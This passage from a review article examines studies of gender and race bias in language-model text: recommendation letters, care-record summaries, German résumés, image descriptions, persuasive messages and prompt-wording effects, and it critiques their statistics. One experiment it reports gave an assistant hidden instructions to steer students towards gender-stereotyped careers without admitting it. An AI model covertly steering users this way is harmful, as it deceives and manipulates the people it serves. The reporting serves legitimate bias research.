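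The researchers also give hand-picked pairs of letters based on the same biography. In one pair, the woman "communicates well with collaborators and fans" and the man is "a standout in the industry". Such pairs illustrate the difference but don't show how common it is. The ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for men included "kind", "generous" and "humble", so those letters were not simply less warm.

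About 61% of the biographies described actors, comedians or writers. The research on human-written letters covered letters for scientists and doctors, which may differ from letters for entertainers.

### What the models invented

Both models added claims that were not in the biographies, and Wan's team tested whether these additions made the gender gap worse. They used a model that classifies whether one text follows from another, and treated any sentence that did not follow from the biography as invented. They then tested whether the invented sentences were less agentic, less positive and less formal than the whole letter for women, and more so for men.

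ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were significantly less agentic than the full letters (*p* = 3 × 10⁻¹²). Wan and colleagues conclude that invention amplifies the bias. But the one-sided test of whether the invented sentences about men were more agentic gave a *p* of 1.00. A *p* that close to 1 occurs only when there is a strong difference in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were also less agentic.

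The same applies to every other measure in both models. ChatGPT's invented sentences were more positive and more formal for both genders, and Alpaca's were more positive but less formal for both. The most likely reason is that general praise, such as a remark about someone's attitude, can rarely be inferred from a biography, whereas a list of film roles can. To show amplification, the researchers would have to show that agentic language dropped more for women than for men.

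### Gender combined with race

Wan and Chang returned to minimal prompts but used more names, models and types of text. They requested biographies, student reviews of professors and recommendation letters from GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each prompt stated the person's race and gender and included one of 40 names, five for each combination. A newer classifier labelled every sentence as agentic or communal. The table gives the percentage of agentic sentences in the letters.

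| Group | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59.9 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| White women | 55.1 | 48.5 | 58.3 |
| Black men | 56.7 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| Black women | 52.3 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Hispanic men | 57.6 | 54.4 | 60.5 |
| Hispanic women | 53.0 | 46.3 | 53.8 |
| Asian men | 57.4 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| Asian women | 52.6 | 48.5 | 57.0 |

In all three models, letters for men were more agentic than letters for women of the same race. The same was true of biographies and reviews, so the result held in all 36 comparisons. The lowest score was always for Black women or Hispanic women, and in Mistral's texts it was always for Hispanic women.

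Wan and Chang conclude that bias is greatest where gender and race intersect. Their evidence is that scores vary more across the eight combinations of gender and race than across the two genders or the four races. But the spread across the eight combinations reflects both the gender gap and the race gap, so it would tend to be larger even if the two gaps simply added together.

In the letters, the gender and race gaps seem simply to add together, with no sign of a further penalty for being both Black and female. Llama 3's agentic share was 4.6 points lower for White women than for White men, and 6.4 points lower for Black men than for White men. Adding these predicts a gap of 11.0 points between Black women and White men, and the actual gap was 10.2. The predicted and actual gaps were 7.9 and 7.5 points for GPT-3.5, and 11.0 and 7.2 points for Mistral.

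### Are the models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang also report that language models show more gender bias than human writers. The table gives the male–female difference in agentic sentences, in percentage points.

| Text | Human writers | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Reviews of professors | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Recommendation letters | no data | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

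Human-written biographies have a larger gap than those written by two of the three models. The researchers found no public collection of human-written letters, so they substituted the machine-written letters from the earlier biography study. Those letters had a gap of 2.3 points, but because they are also machine-written, the comparison provides no evidence about how people write letters.

Only the reviews support the claim, and the human figure for reviews averages very uneven results. Reviews of men were 22 points more agentic than reviews of women in accounting, but 10 points less agentic in fine arts. Some of these results come from as few as 10 or 20 reviews of women. The human reviews and biographies also describe real people whose work differed, whereas the models were given the same occupations or departments for both genders.

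The 2.3-point gap in letters based on full biographies was about half the 4.7-point gap GPT-3.5 had when the prompt gave little more than a name, age and job. Models may rely less on gender when they have more facts about a person, though the two sets of letters also differed in model versions and in the people described.

### Two hundred names and six prompts

Kaplan and colleagues tested the usual claim that letters about women are more communal and letters about men more agentic. They preregistered their predictions and used the 100 most popular names for each gender in the United States over the past century. Research assistants entered the prompts by hand in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, using GPT-3.5, and started a new session for each letter.

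There were three short prompts and a longer version of each. Each prompt produced one letter per name, for 1,200 letters across all six prompts. Another 200 letters for James and Mary brought the total to 1,400. The table shows which gender's letters contained significantly more words from each list.

| Purpose of the letter | Communal list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | no difference | no difference |
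| Research position in Colorado | no difference | no difference |
| Early career award | no difference | men |
| Award for an outstanding biological scientist's achievement and innovation | women | women |
| Kind colleague award | women | men |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | women | women |

Women's letters contained more communal words than men's for three of the six prompts, and men's letters never contained significantly more. Kaplan and colleagues count four prompts because they include the research position, for which women's letters contained more words from the separate list of words to avoid. Agentic words were more common in men's letters for the two short award prompts, but more common in women's letters for the longer versions.

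With both longer award prompts, letters for women contained more agentic and more communal language than letters for men. A single score that subtracts communal from agentic language would hide this. The results fit poorly with the simple account that the two kinds of language are alternatives, so that a letter that makes a woman sound warmer also makes her sound less capable. They better fit a weaker account, in which GPT-3.5 often added communal praise for women, while its agentic praise varied with the request.

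Length alone probably didn't cause the reversal, because adding Colorado to the research prompt made it longer but produced no gender difference in agentic language. The longer award prompts added words of praise, such as "outstanding" and "hardworking", and the model may have responded to them differently for women and men. They also changed the award itself, so the results don't show which change mattered.

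The letters for James and Mary weaken an explanation based only on the prompt. All 200 letters used the short early-career prompt, which had produced more agentic words for the 100 men's names than for the 100 women's names. But Mary's letters contained more agentic and more communal words than James's. A study with only those two names would have reached the opposite conclusion about agentic language from the study with 200 names.

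The way the researchers produced the letters may also have contributed. Five assistants each made about 40 letters per prompt, over several days. If some assistants handled mostly women's names and others mostly men's, a difference between accounts or days could look like a gender difference. The longer colleague prompt gave significant differences on 24 of 28 measures, an unusually large number for 100 letters per gender, and only ten of those differences were in the predicted direction.

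The most consistent finding was that women's letters had higher "clout" scores with five of the six prompts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this reflects a paternalistic tone. A simpler possibility is that ChatGPT used pronouns more often for women. With the same five prompts, women's letters also contained more references to people, which raise the clout score. These references may include pronouns, since LIWC's social category included "him" and "her" in Madera's study.

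### A newer model and a surgical residency

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, tested ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025. They wrote 30 descriptions of a mentor's relationship with an applicant to an orthopaedic surgery residency. Each description had two versions, one for Hannah and one for Eric, which differed only in name and pronouns. They compared ChatGPT's letters within each pair, using LIWC and the same agentic and communal word lists as Kaplan and colleagues.

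The letters were about equally long, at 310 words for Hannah and 305 for Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, while communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%. The summary scores for clout, emotional tone, authenticity and analytical language did not differ significantly either. Hannah's letters had more auxiliary verbs such as "can" (*p* = 0.045), more words about communication (*p* = 0.047) and more personal pronouns (*p* = 0.005).

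In a second round, the applicant was always called Alex and only the pronouns differed. None of the three differences appeared again, but the women's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable" (3.27% against 2.79%, *p* = 0.003).

Mao and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that ChatGPT's letters contain systematic gender differences. They ran 60 tests in the two rounds, not counting the categories for male and female words, which served as a check. Chance alone would produce about three significant results at the 5% level, and they found four. None of the four would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 30 tests in its own round.

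The results also don't show that the letters were equal. The published averages and *p*-values imply approximate 95% confidence intervals of 14% fewer to 11% more agentic words in Hannah's letters than in Eric's, and 31% fewer to 26% more communal words. The communal odds ratio of 0.91 in the Kelly and Joseph letters implies a gap of about 10%, which the Hannah and Eric study could easily have missed.

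Human-written letters in this field may also differ unusually little by gender. Mao and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no significant bias against women in letters for orthopaedic residencies.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Names | How it measured agentic language | Agentic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, minimal prompts | GPT-3.5 | 2 | word lists | more for men |
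| Wan and colleagues, biographies | GPT-3.5, Alpaca | many | sentence classifier | more for men |
| Wan and Chang | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 40 | sentence classifier | more for men |
| Kaplan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 200 | word lists | depends on the prompt |
| Mao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.0 | 2, then 1 | word lists | no clear difference |

The choice of model can't explain most of the disagreement, because every study except the newest used a version of GPT-3.5.

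Part of the difference between Kaplan's reversal and Wan and Chang's consistent gap may come from the measurements. The classifiers had only two labels, so a larger share of communal sentences meant a smaller share of agentic ones. Suppose agentic words make up 2.0% of men's letters and 2.2% of women's, and communal words make up 0.8% and 1.2%. By word count, women's letters are more agentic. But agentic words are 71% of the combined total for men and only 65% for women, so by share, women's letters are less agentic. The same letters could therefore produce both findings.

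The classifiers may also have responded to gender itself. The sentences they labelled still contained "he" and "she", and the underlying language model was trained on ordinary text. If that model associated "she" with communal language, the classifiers could have labelled identical praise differently for a man and a woman. Swapping the pronouns in finished letters and classifying them again would show how much of the gap comes from the classifiers.

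Kaplan and Mao used the same agentic and communal lists, so the lists can't explain why their results differ. Mao's newer model may not explain it either. Kaplan's two prompts about a research position produced no gender difference on either list, even with GPT-3.5, and a letter for a residency is closer to those than to an award nomination. Mao's prompts also gave the model more information about the applicant. In the bedtime stories, one of the newest models had the largest gap, so newer models don't always show smaller gaps.

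Running Kaplan's 200 names and six prompts through current models, with several letters per name, would separate the model's effect from the prompt's. Scoring those letters with both word lists and a classifier would show how much the result depends on the scoring method. None of these studies tested how selection committees respond to the machine-written letters, so they don't show whether the differences matter to candidates.

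## Summaries, résumés, image descriptions and messages

A model that writes a persona invents the person's history along with the adjectives, so "resilient" may follow from a plot in which a woman overcomes prejudice. A summary, résumé or caption starts from material that the user supplies. If two versions of that material differ only in gender, a consistent difference between the outputs must come from the gender cue, as in the letters that ChatGPT wrote from gender-swapped biographies. Researchers can also check the output against the source for omissions, which they cannot do with an invented persona. For example, a summary of a woman's care record might leave out details of her health.

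Rickman based his study of care records on a definition called counterfactual fairness. A model is fair in this sense if every possible output *y* is equally probable for a woman and a man with the same facts *x*:

P(*y* | *x*, woman) = P(*y* | *x*, man)

The definition suits outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. Two summaries of the same note nearly always differ by chance, so Rickman compared word counts across thousands of summaries.

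### Care records

The 617 notes described 361 women and 256 men with an average age of 82.5. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then wrote the gender-swapped copies. Rickman dropped any pair whose versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, ignoring gendered words such as "man". Gemma, Llama 3 and two models from 2019 (Google's T5 and Meta's BART) then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

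Rickman first counted words on four themes. The table gives the totals for the two newer models.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

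Gemma used 5% to 10% more words about health and appearance for men, and all three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. The result for appearance reverses the usual pattern in books and personas, but the words probably have a different meaning here, because care records are more likely to describe a man as underweight than as handsome.

In its descriptions, Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Its descriptions of women more often mentioned "needs" (3,656 against 3,209) or an impaired "ability" (445 against 306). But "able" was also more common for men (848 against 689), so Gemma stated more plainly what men could and could not do, rather than simply presenting them as more helpless.

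Among the very common words, "text" had the most uneven split, with 5,042 uses for women and 2,726 for men. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", but opened a man's by describing him directly. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Few of the words that differed significantly by gender describe traits, and "independent", which Gemma used for Mrs Smith, is not among them. The study is better evidence about which needs summaries mention, and how directly, than about how they describe character.

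Most of the difference came from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the note. When the man's summary listed a condition and the woman's did not, Gemma had usually left it out of hers.

The other models didn't share Gemma's pattern. BART used "disabled" 18 times for women and never for men, the opposite of Gemma. It also used "emotional" 33 times for women and six times for men, but "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. T5's use of only two words differed between women and men, "happy" and "gardening", both more common for men, and Llama 3 showed no differences. Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 invented notes and again found differences in Gemma and none in Llama 3, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between them.

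A word can matter to the person described even when it is too rare for a significance test. BART called women's decisions "unwise" 12 times and men's five times, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case, the woman's summary ended with a sentence about her unwise decisions that the man's summary lacked. A care manager would read that sentence whether or not the overall difference was statistically significant.

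Before scoring any summaries, Rickman tested three sentiment classifiers on the male and female versions of the original notes, a check that the studies of recommendation letters lacked. One scored the same note differently for a man and a woman, so he discarded that classifier. The other two both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, but their scores correlated at only 0.09, so they can hardly have been measuring the same thing.

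### Résumés in German

Writing a résumé leaves a model more room to invent details than writing a summary does. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous questionnaires that real applicants had completed for a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 each wrote 1,200 résumés, with instructions to fill any gaps realistically.

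The researchers counted words from German lists of agentic and communal terms and found no consistent gender difference in any model family. They published the distributions without a significance test, so there could still be a small difference. The questionnaires may explain much of the result. Each applicant had ticked about 95 options, including personal and social skills such as endurance and empathy. These answers gave the models trait words to use, so their descriptions may have depended less on the applicant's name.

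Leininger and colleagues removed names and personal details from the résumés, converted feminine job titles to a common form, and trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the remaining word frequencies. It was still correct for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of those from the middle-sized Qwen model, against 50% by chance. Predictions of whether the removed name was German or Turkish were close to chance.

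Much of the signal came from *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which was associated with women in all three models. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into a single form, and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. Leininger and colleagues conclude that overtly gendered wording was not the main cause. This is doubtful for GPT-4o-mini, because they left *Fachkraft* separate from the merged form. If the model wrote *Fachmann* for men and *Fachkraft* for women, the merged form would still identify the men. Merging all three words would show how much of the signal remains.

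Only the Qwen model's list of the most reliable clues included an agentic trait word, *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented"). It pointed to a man in all 30 repetitions of the analysis, as did *Sport*. Recovering gender from a text with a classifier therefore doesn't show that the text describes women and men as different kinds of people, because the classifier may be relying on which of two names for the same job the text uses.

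### Career plans and their human co-authors

*Contaminated Collaboration* examined the wording of text that people wrote with a model's help. The researchers wrote four short biographies of students, each in a male and a female version, and balanced them for agentic and communal content. Llama 3.3 wrote career plans from these biographies under one of two hidden instructions. The neutral instruction was to rely on the person's experience and skills. The biased one was to steer men towards typically male occupations and women towards typically female ones without admitting it.

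Next, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan in a supervised laboratory, either alone or with one of the two assistants. Those with an assistant had to send it at least three prompts. The table gives the average percentage of sentences that Wan and Chang's classifier labelled agentic.

| Who wrote the plan | Plans for men | Plans for women |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, neutral instruction | 61.0 | 59.1 |
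| Model alone, biased instruction | 63.1 | 28.8 |
| Students without AI | 75.0 | 63.2 |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Students with the biased assistant | 72.3 | 48.1 |

The bias passed into the students' essays. The agentic share for women was significantly lower with the biased assistant than with the neutral one (*p* = 0.023) or with none (*p* = 0.037), while the share for men barely changed. Students with the biased assistant also recommended an occupation that matched the stereotype in 30 of 42 essays, compared with 16 of 41 with the neutral assistant and 18 of 40 without AI. No student who used either assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

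Part of the drop in agentic language probably comes from the choice of job. The biased instruction was about occupations, and a plan to become a nurse will contain more sentences about caring for people than a plan to become an engineer, whoever writes it. The paper also suggests that students can unknowingly internalise the stereotypes, but the essays can't show this, because a student can adapt the assistant's sentences without believing them.

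Students who worked without AI already wrote less agentically about women than about men (*p* = 0.045). The gap was smaller with the neutral assistant, and the paper suggests that a carefully configured model may reduce stereotyping. The evidence for this is weak, because the two gaps differ by only about 1.2 standard errors and most of the change came from less agentic plans for men, not more agentic plans for women. By the same calculation, the gap with the biased assistant exceeded the gap without AI by about 1.7 standard errors, so even the main result is clearer for the essays about women than for the difference between the genders.

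### Descriptions of pictures

In image studies, the person's appearance indicates gender, so the written prompt needn't mention it. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used 171,000 synthetic images in matched sets. The images in each set showed the same scene, such as a doctor in a hospital, but varied the person's gender, race or body type. Five open models and GPT-4o produced over 57 million responses in total to prompts such as "What are 5 keywords that describe the characteristics of this person?"

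To find typical words, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which compares a word's frequency in descriptions of one group with its frequency overall:

PMI(*w*, group) = log₂( P(*w* | group) / P(*w*) )

This measure, like the odds ratio, favours rare words. GPT-4o then selected the words that could reinforce a stereotype, and human checkers agreed with 82% of its selections. The lists for Black women included "sassy" for three of the six models, and "bossy", "curvy" and "busty" for some. The lists for Black men included "basketball", "rapper" and "jail". The words for women were more often about temperament and body shape, and those for men about activities and crime. GPT-4o's own list for Black women had no personality words, only words about hair, places, music and a disease.

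These lists come from the extremes of a huge sample, and Howard and colleagues say that most descriptions were neutral about race and gender. On average, though, descriptions of obese and old people used the fewest words from the competence dictionary of Nicolas, Bai and Fiske. When the models rated job performance from 1 to 10, obese people scored lower than thin people, but women and men of the same build scored about the same. A study that varied only gender would have missed the effect of body type, the strongest cue in these pictures.

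Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, also controlled the colour of the image. They generated 18,360 pictures of people in 102 occupations and asked eight models to "Describe this person objectively." Among words related to competence, "distinguished", "responsibility" and "intellectual" were typical of descriptions of men, and "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty" of descriptions of women. Among words related to warmth, "lively" and "welcoming" were typical for men, and "confident" and "strong" for women.

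Their numerical scores seem to contradict the first of these lists. Descriptions of men scored significantly lower on competence in seven of the eight models and higher on warmth in six. The way the scores work may explain this. The researchers turned each description into an embedding and measured its similarity to a set of warmth words (*w*) and a set of competence words (*c*). They then corrected for the similarity *d* between the two sets:

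warmth = (*w* − *d* × *c*) / (1 − *d*²)

competence = (*c* − *d* × *w*) / (1 − *d*²)

If the two sets are alike, as lists of compliments tend to be, a higher similarity to one set lowers the score for the other. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and a description has a similarity of 0.30 to both sets, so that both scores are 0.17. If only the similarity to competence words changes, rising to 0.35, the competence score rises to 0.31 and the warmth score falls to 0.06, although the description is no less warm. Gender significantly affected both scores in six models, and in all six the scores moved in opposite directions. The embedding also covers the whole description, so words like "man" and "she" could shift the scores on their own. The word lists are therefore better evidence about traits than the scores, and they fit the familiar link between women and looks.

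Another weakness of synthetic pictures is that the image generator redraws the whole person and may give women softer poses or more elegant clothes. A model that writes "graceful" could then be describing the picture accurately, and the stereotype would come from the generator. Colour alone also affected the descriptions, with all eight models' descriptions scoring lower on competence for blue-toned images than for red ones.

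Editing real photographs avoids most of this problem. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a method that alters only the face and keeps the clothing, pose, expression and background. But the models in that study chose between two faces in questions about income, education and safety, so they produced no trait words.

### Messages addressed to women and men

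A message to someone usually describes something other than that person. In a message to a brother, Llama 3.3 used "a game-changer for our careers" to describe learning a language. The persuasive appeals a model uses for women and men may differ because of a stereotype, but these differences should be counted separately from adjectives for a person's character.

Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 requests for personal messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap shifts, and 150 for political arguments. Each request had a version for a female and a male recipient. GPT-4o then judged the paired answers from 13 models on 19 features of style, with scores from −3 to 3. Because such judges can favour whichever text comes first, it scored every pair twice, in both orders:

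score = (first score − score with the order reversed) / 2

If the judge gives +1 both times because it prefers whichever text comes first, the result is 0. If it gives +2 and then −1, the result is 1.5.

All the models generally wrote more affectionate, polite, communal and emotional text for women, and text that was more direct, agentic and reliant on logic for men. Messages from the newer GPT-5 differed more by gender than GPT-4.1's. People who compared Llama 3.3's texts also tended to judge the ones for women as warmer and the ones for men as more agentic.

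The researchers also replaced words such as "woman" with neutral ones and had GPT-4o judge Llama 3.3's texts again. The order of the 19 differences hardly changed, with rank correlations of about 0.99. This is good evidence that the judge wasn't just reacting to gendered words, although the differences could have shrunk without changing order. The personal messages are the more convincing half of the study because "my female coworker" mentions gender only in passing, whereas a request for an argument "targeting a female audience" practically tells the model to tailor its text to women.

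Islam gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large an openly targeted task, which was to write short messages for or against fossil fuels aimed at men or women of a given age. The main set had 1,320 messages. One measure compared words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", with hedges, such as "might" and "could":

certainty = (certain − hedged) / (certain + hedged)

All three models scored higher in messages to men than in messages to women. GPT-4o, for example, scored −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women (*p* = 0.0003). Other signs of forcefulness were less consistent. Only GPT-4o used significantly more high-agency verbs for men, and Mistral's messages to women contained more commands. The verb count is also unreliable, since the program apparently counted the nouns "storms" and "waves" as high-agency verbs in two of the printed examples.

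The adjectives most typical of each gender are of several kinds. GPT-4o's list for women included "warm", "lush" and "southwest", and its list for men included "smart", "tall" and "unspoiled". Some of these describe scenery or a region. Others may flatter the reader, and so both address and describe that person. Llama 3.3's list for women included "independent" and "empowered", so the praise of women's independence found in GPT-3.5's personas may also occur in messages.

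Islam also reports that adding a theme and a region to the prompt amplified the gender differences. The comparison set had only eight messages per gender from each model, too few for the analyses of style and persuasion. Islam ran those analyses only on the larger set, so the claim of amplification has no baseline for those measures.

### Distance from real use

The care-record study comes closest to actual workplace use. Its notes are real, and care services in Britain and the United States already use language models to summarise such files. But Rickman ran small models on his own equipment, with notes of 200 to 500 words, whereas a full record can span decades. Rickman did not ask care managers to set priorities from the summaries, so the longer wait for Mrs Smith is a reasonable but untested fear.

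The student experiment observed people using a model's text, but its large effect appeared only when the assistant had hidden instructions to stereotype. The résumé study used real applicants' answers with invented names. None of these studies sampled requests that people had sent to a chatbot, so they can't show how often users mention gender, how much other information they supply, or whether they delete an adjective that doesn't fit.

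Swapping genders also limits which cases researchers can study. Rickman began with 2,030 notes that met the minimum length and kept 617 after removing duplicates, long notes, imperfect swaps and notes about subjects such as domestic violence. In notes about such subjects, the choice between "unable to leave" and "independent" could matter more than in most of the notes he kept.

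## How prompt wording, language and training stage change the pattern

Most of the results so far come from fully trained models given a few prompts in one language. When Kaplan and colleagues lengthened their prompts for award letters, the gender difference in ChatGPT's agentic language reversed. Other researchers have deliberately varied a test's conditions to see how much its results change.

### Mentioning gender in the prompt

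In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss prompted six open instruction-tuned models with a physical feature, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "he", "she" and "they" for a person with that feature. They used four task formats and varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. In one format, for example, some prompts asked for the "word" that comes to mind and others for the "gendered pronoun".

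To compare two versions of a prompt, they measured how much probability moved between the pronouns:

shift = ½ × ( |P₁(he) − P₂(he)| + |P₁(she) − P₂(she)| + |P₁(they) − P₂(they)| )

If a model went from 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" to 30%, 20% and 50%, the shift would be 0.4. A shift of 0 means the prompt change made no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

In all six models, prompts that mentioned gender or gave an instruction made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, with "she" in between. The average shift was about 0.5 for most of the models. Mentioning gender had the larger effect, around 0.6, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where it had little effect. Adding an instruction usually had a smaller and less predictable effect. Only 1.5% of the answers that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so "they" rarely just delayed a gendered answer.

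Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned to give more neutral answers when a prompt resembles a bias test. Some of the shift has a simpler explanation. The prompts asked different questions, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" isn't equivalent to asking for a word. The printed multiple-choice prompts that don't mention gender also offer "he" and "she", while those that mention it offer "he" and "they". If the models saw exactly these options, the change in options would have increased the use of "they" in that format.

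A second experiment, by Gao and Kreiss, used an existing test in which models decide, for instance, whether women or men prefer a field of study. The researchers put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and changed nothing else. The table shows the bias scores of four sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model, on one set of questions. Positive scores mean the answers followed the stereotype.

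| Model | Original prompt | With the added words |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Three words in the prompt eliminated most of the measured bias, and reversed it in one model, but they may not have removed the stereotype. In the largest model, entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are split, fell from 0.96 to 0.35. With two possible answers, 0.35 would mean that about 93% of them named the same gender. If a model answers "women" to nearly every question, its answers can't vary much by subject, so its bias score drops whatever associations it has learned.

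These experiments concern pronouns, and adjectives may be less sensitive to the prompt. But they show that a result from one prompt may be a poor predictor of what the model does with another.

### Labels, surnames and interviews

In the pronoun tests, mentioning gender made the answers more neutral. In descriptions of people, naming the group seems to do the opposite. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of telling a model which person to play. They combined three formats with three ways of indicating gender and ethnicity:

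| Format | Cue |
|---|---|
| direct: "You are a Hispanic woman" | an explicit label, such as "a Hispanic woman" |
| third person: "Think of a Hispanic woman" | a form-like category, such as "gender 'female'" |
| interview: the character has already answered questions about identity | a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia" |

The 15 groups combined three genders with five ethnicities, as in the personas of Cheng and colleagues. Five instruction-tuned models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, with 100 answers for each combination of group, prompt type and wording. That makes 27,000 self-descriptions per model before exclusions. The researchers used Marked Words to count the words that distinguished each group.

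Titles and surnames produced fewer distinguishing words than explicit labels, and interviews produced fewer than direct instructions. The table shows the average change in the number of words per group. Every change is statistically significant.

| Model | Title and surname instead of a label | Interview instead of a direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
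| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |

For scale, the same analysis found about 26 distinguishing words in the self-descriptions Llama 3.3 70B wrote as White men when the prompt used a label and a direct instruction. Rewording a prompt without changing its type made a significant difference in only one of the five models. A study that tries several paraphrases of "You are a woman" could therefore find stable results and miss the larger effect of switching to a title and name such as "Ms. Garcia".

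These figures average over all 15 groups, and the differences between groups mostly followed ethnicity. Hispanic personas had significantly more distinguishing words than White ones in four models, as did Middle Eastern personas in three. Some of the extra words were Spanish, because models sometimes answered in Spanish when the prompt described the person as Hispanic. They almost never did so when the prompt used a title and surname, so part of the drop in the table is unrelated to gender.

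The results for gender are more modest. The number of distinguishing words did not differ significantly between women and men in any model, and it was higher for non-binary people only in OLMo 2 7B, by about 2.6 words. But the words themselves differed. The most frequent distinguishing words included "blonde", "slender" and "approachable" for White women; "straightforward", "stubble" and "honesty" for White men; and "gender", "identity" and "pronouns" for White non-binary people.

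"Resilience" and "strength" were on the lists for both Black men and Black women. Cheng and colleagues had found "resilient" and "resilience" mostly in personas of women of colour, so "resilience" seems less specific to women in these newer models.

In four of the five models, self-descriptions and bios also varied less in content for women and non-binary people than for men. Titles and surnames increased the variety in all five models. They also significantly reduced the share of non-binary self-descriptions that contained words such as "gender" and "identity", as did the interview format. This reduction is the study's clearest evidence that changing the prompt can reduce the emphasis on gender in descriptions.

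Discarded answers could exaggerate the benefit. The researchers removed answers in which the model refused or spoke as an AI, and for some combinations this left no answers from Gemma, especially with interviews and non-binary personas. Marked Words finds fewer significant words in a smaller set of texts, so missing answers could look like reduced stereotyping. They can't explain the whole effect, because three of the models lost at most 2.4% of their answers and showed the same drop.

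A title and surname are also a weaker cue. "Mx." is rare in ordinary text, and one model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. A model can't apply a stereotype to a group it doesn't recognise. That may suit someone who wants a less clichéd biography, but a researcher learns little from it about how the model describes people it does recognise as non-binary.

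### English, Hindi and an assigned personality

When Zhao and colleagues had models pick words from a list, the models chose communal words more often for women in all six languages tested. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) compared free text instead and also varied the character's personality.

In the study, six models wrote short texts in the voice of someone working in India, such as a teacher's lesson plan or a police officer's incident report. The prompts covered 50 occupations, half of them stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Some prompts gave the occupation alone or with a gender. The rest also specified a man or a woman and added one of 18 personality descriptions, one for the high and one for the low level of each of nine traits. Six traits came from HEXACO, a general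 model of personality that includes agreeableness and emotionality. The other three were the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model wrote 3,900 texts, for a total of 23,400.

To score the texts, the researchers put male-stereotyped words into simple sentences, converted the sentences to embeddings and averaged them. They did the same for female-stereotyped words. Each sentence in a generated text then received the score

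score = similarity to the male average − similarity to the female average

A positive score means the sentence leans male. Each text received the score of its most extreme sentence. Averaging the sentence scores instead gave the same direction for 87% of texts.

The table shows the percentage of texts that leaned male.

| Model | English, no personality | English, with personality | Hindi, no personality | Hindi, with personality |
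|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 57.3 | 64.9 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.0 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 64.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55.3 | 55.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.7 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 56.3 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 39.3 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 59.4 |

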